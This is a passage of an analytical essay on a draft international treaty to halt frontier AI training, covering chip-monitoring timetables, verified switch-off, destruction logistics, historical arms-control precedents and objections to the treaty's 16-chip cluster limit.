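Except for the very largest clusters, the appendix's deadlines nearly match the last column, so most clusters would come under monitoring at about the time they could finish a banned training run. The timetable in the notes is much looser. In ten days, 100,000 H100s could perform 85 times the banned number of operations.

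The appendix also allows two years for clusters of 16 to 100, although the article gives 120 days for everything. Two years is more realistic for clusters that small. The drafters admit that any staged timetable gives states more chances to hide chips. Their one-day deadline for the largest sites assumes that governments have located those sites and trained the inspectors before the treaty takes effect.

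### Verified switch-off

If the technical body decides that inspectors can't be sure what a group of chips is doing, the operator must switch the chips off, and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Barnett, one of the treaty's drafters, describes this as a last resort because it ends the income from running existing models.

Shutting chips off might not remain a last resort for long. The drafters expect that, until better monitoring technology is ready, chips will have to be either permanently inspected on site or shut off. A government that refused to have foreign inspectors permanently in its data centres would then have to shut its chips off.

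Checking that a large site is off should be fairly easy. At a site with 10,000 H100s, a meter on the building's power supply would show whether most of them were running. But a hundred of the chips use so little power that an operator could pass it off as lighting and ventilation, so inspectors would also want to unplug the servers and seal their power connections.

Switching the chips back on would be just as easy, and other countries would have little time to respond. If a government expelled the inspectors and restored power to 100,000 H100s, it could pass 10²⁴ operations in under three hours and complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 12 days.

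### Destruction

Under the draft, a broken or surplus chip counts as a working one until officials certify its destruction. Owners may not destroy chips without supervision or sell the parts without permission. Without these rules, a government could report chips as scrapped and keep them.

A country leaving the treaty would have to give 12 months' notice. During that time it would have to send its large clusters to a place the Executive Council approved, or make them permanently unusable. The Council could also order a country that broke the rules to give up hardware. If sanctions and other pressure failed, or in an emergency, the draft would allow states to sabotage, seize or bomb the chips.

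An earlier version of the treaty, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, noted that gathering chips would make them easier to destroy. The November text replaces "destroy" with "disable". With either wording, a government that signed would move its chips into declared buildings that other states had reserved the right to attack, which gives a distrustful government a strong reason to hold some back.

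### What a million chips would involve

Suppose the technical body had to collect and destroy a million H100s, about 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Nvidia's own eight-GPU H100 server weighs about 130 kg, and a common layout has four of these servers in a rack.

| Item | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 1,000,000 ÷ 8 | 125,000 |
| Racks | 125,000 ÷ 4 | 31,250 |
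| Weight of servers | 125,000 × 130 kg | 16,250 tonnes |
| Lorry loads | 125,000 ÷ 26 | about 4,800 |
| Price in mid-2025 | 1,000,000 × $31,250 | $31 billion |

The estimate of lorry loads is based on one server per pallet, with no stacking. A hundred lorries making one trip a day would finish in seven weeks, so moving the chips is a modest job, at least within one country.

Inspectors would have to identify every server before it was destroyed, because spot checks could miss 1% of the chips, enough for a cluster of 10,000 that could reach the banned level in just over a day. The alleged use of dummy servers in the Supermicro case suggests that inspectors should also switch the machines on. If each server took ten minutes, 100 teams working eight hours a day would need 26 days to check them all.

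Chips meant to stay in use would be harder to move than chips due to be destroyed, because they need somewhere to run. At 700 watts each, a million H100s need 700 MW for the chips alone and about 1,000 MW for the whole site. The drafters accept that some countries would have to build more data-centre space. Building 1,000 MW of it in 120 days would be very hard, so some relocated chips would probably go into storage first.

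The purchase price depends on the chips' model and age, and every $1,000 change in the price per chip changes the total by $1 billion. Megaspeed's average import price gives a slightly higher total, $34 billion. But newer chips provide more computing for the money, which should hold down the value of used H100s. At the $30,000 to $40,000 that Nvidia's chief executive quoted for a Blackwell chip in 2024, chips with the computing power of a million H100s would cost $12 billion to $16 billion.

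A million Blackwell chips would cost $30 billion to $40 billion and fill about 13,900 of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks. Each rack weighs nearly two tons, so together they would weigh up to 28,000 tons. Destroying the chips would remove 2.5 times as much computing power as destroying a million H100s, at a similar cost.

The draft avoids most of this expense by letting owners keep their chips. Governments could buy chips outright, but the appendix also suggests offering cheap electricity to owners who move their chips to a monitored site. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, electricity for a million H100s would cost about $700 million a year, so paying the whole bill for four years would cost less than a tenth of the chips' purchase price. Owners whose chips had to stay off would gain nothing from cheap electricity and would presumably demand far more compensation.

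### Missiles and chemical weapons

Governments have carried out verified destruction on a large scale before. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846 within three years, while the other side's inspectors watched. The treaty allowed 13 years of inspections in total. At certain former missile factories, inspectors could stay permanently and weigh, or sometimes X-ray, departing vehicles.

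Destruction under the Chemical Weapons Convention took much longer. Its members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents and 97 production facilities, and they have verifiably destroyed most of the facilities. The original deadline for destroying the agents was 2007, but the United States did not finish until July 2023. Declarations were also incomplete. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes, yet international investigators concluded that it used sarin, a nerve agent, in 2017.

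Chips would be safer to destroy than nerve agents or rocket fuel, but there would be far more of them. The million-chip example has 46 servers for every missile covered by the 1987 treaty. Most AI chips also belong to companies that make money from them, whereas the missiles belonged to governments and earned nothing. A government would therefore have to overcome opposition at home as well as distrust abroad.

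### Controlling only new chips

It would be much easier to build controls into new chips and let the old ones wear out. Production is concentrated in a few factories, and computing capacity has been growing so fast that new chips soon provide most of it. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this would take over a year. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) also expects the uncontrolled share to fall as new chips spread, but warns that a large part of the world's capacity would stay outside the system during a long transition.

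The drafters reject this plan because they think the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. A million unmonitored chips can train the same model no matter how many monitored chips exist elsewhere. The drafters are right if the goal is to prevent anyone from reaching a fixed level of capability.

Ageing out would also take longer than a chip's lifespan, because the wait begins only when the last uncontrolled chip is sold. Petrie notes that new hardware typically takes years to design and manufacture. If every chip sold from January 2029 had controls, and chips lasted three to six years, the last uncontrolled chips would leave service between the end of 2031 and the end of 2034. If they retired at a steady rate over those three years, a sixth would still be running in mid-2034, or 3.3 million chips out of a stock of 20 million.

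A treaty might slow the retirement of old chips. Companies often retire working chips because newer ones make better use of the same power and space. The draft would let the Executive Council limit chip production to replacements and modest growth, which would give owners a reason to keep old chips longer.

### Registering the old chips and guaranteeing the new

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes that new data-centre chips come with flexHEG, a sealed processor that checks what the chip is doing. Officials would use makers' records to take a census of older chips, register them and inspect a random sample on site. Owners would send some of the older chips back to be retrofitted.

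They expect the census to cover a very large share of the chips fairly easily, because a few multinational companies hold most of them and already keep records for export control. But they don't expect it to be complete, partly because governments could make companies falsify records. They would probably exempt gaming chips, which would be impractical to recall. They think the data-centre chips missed by the census could be reduced until their computing power was comparable to that of other minor sources, such as gaming chips.

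Aarne and Petrie can accept such gaps because they have a different goal. They argue that better algorithms help the owners of large clusters too, so the most capable models will still come from places that inspectors can see, and those owners could use their models to defend against weaker ones. The MIRI drafters doubt that defence would always keep up, and give biological weapons as a possible example. If they are right, a registry with known gaps would not be enough. But if the goal is to slow development or check that companies follow safety rules, such a registry looks much more worthwhile than moving every cluster of 17 chips.

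### Objections to the draft

The limit of 16 is so low that the drafters doubt whether governments could enforce it fully. They think clusters of 10,000 are probably easy to find, but those below 100 may be quite difficult. Koopmanschap and Barten also conclude that finding hidden chips would be the first part of such a treaty to fail as the limit dropped. The drafters reply that most computing power is in large clusters, and that whistleblowers and a ban on some AI research would help with the rest.

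Someone could also train a model across many small clusters that each look legal. A thousand clusters of 16 H100s could reach 10²⁴ operations in about a week, even if the slow links between them wasted 90% of their capacity. Barnett suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, as the draft already does, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Lowering the limit on cluster size would also work, but it would make the search for chips more intrusive.

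Better algorithms are a more serious problem because they reduce the computing needed for a given level of capability. The drafters estimate that this amount falls by a factor of three each year. To have the same effect, the limit would have to drop from 16 chips to five after one year and to fewer than two after two years. Barnett cites estimates of up to 60-fold a year. At that rate, even one H100 would be too many within a year. A reader of MIRI's post on the thresholds objected that superintelligence might need only 10²⁰ operations, or 27 hours on one H100, and that nobody could enforce a limit that low.

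This is why the draft also bans research into more efficient training. The drafters call the ban regrettable but necessary, and hope it can be narrow. The ban would be harder to verify than the limits on chips, because a few researchers with ordinary computers can make progress unnoticed.

The 16-chip limit also works only if nobody has already released a dangerous model. Barnett notes that the largest openly available models take up about 1,000 gigabytes, which fits within the 1,280 gigabytes that the draft allows in an unmonitored cluster. The drafters judged in August 2025 that running existing models did not obviously speed up work towards superintelligence. Models have since become much better at AI research, so that judgement no longer looks safe. If it is wrong, inspectors would have to monitor how people use models as well as how they train them, and track even smaller clusters.

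To address concerns about sovereignty, the draft offers sensitive sites, such as military data centres, more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors. That might persuade a defence ministry to cooperate, but rivals would suspect those sites most. Barnett adds that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand. Countries that stayed out could keep developing AI, though MIRI replies in a separate post that a coalition controlling advanced chips, factories and cloud services could deter them. The draft would let members have chips and generally deny them to everyone else, which gives countries that can't make their own an incentive to join.

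The drafters concede that the halt would give up useful new AI, cost industry money and end America's lead. They answer that existing models would remain available and that developers could still build specialised systems, for example in medicine. But existing models would remain available only if monitoring worked well enough for the chips to stay on.

Others might find the draft too lenient. If governments destroyed the existing chips and the factories that make them, a country that broke the treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild. The drafters decided that the extra time was not clearly worth losing every use of AI chips. They also acknowledge that, as of mid-2025, neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree even to their milder version.
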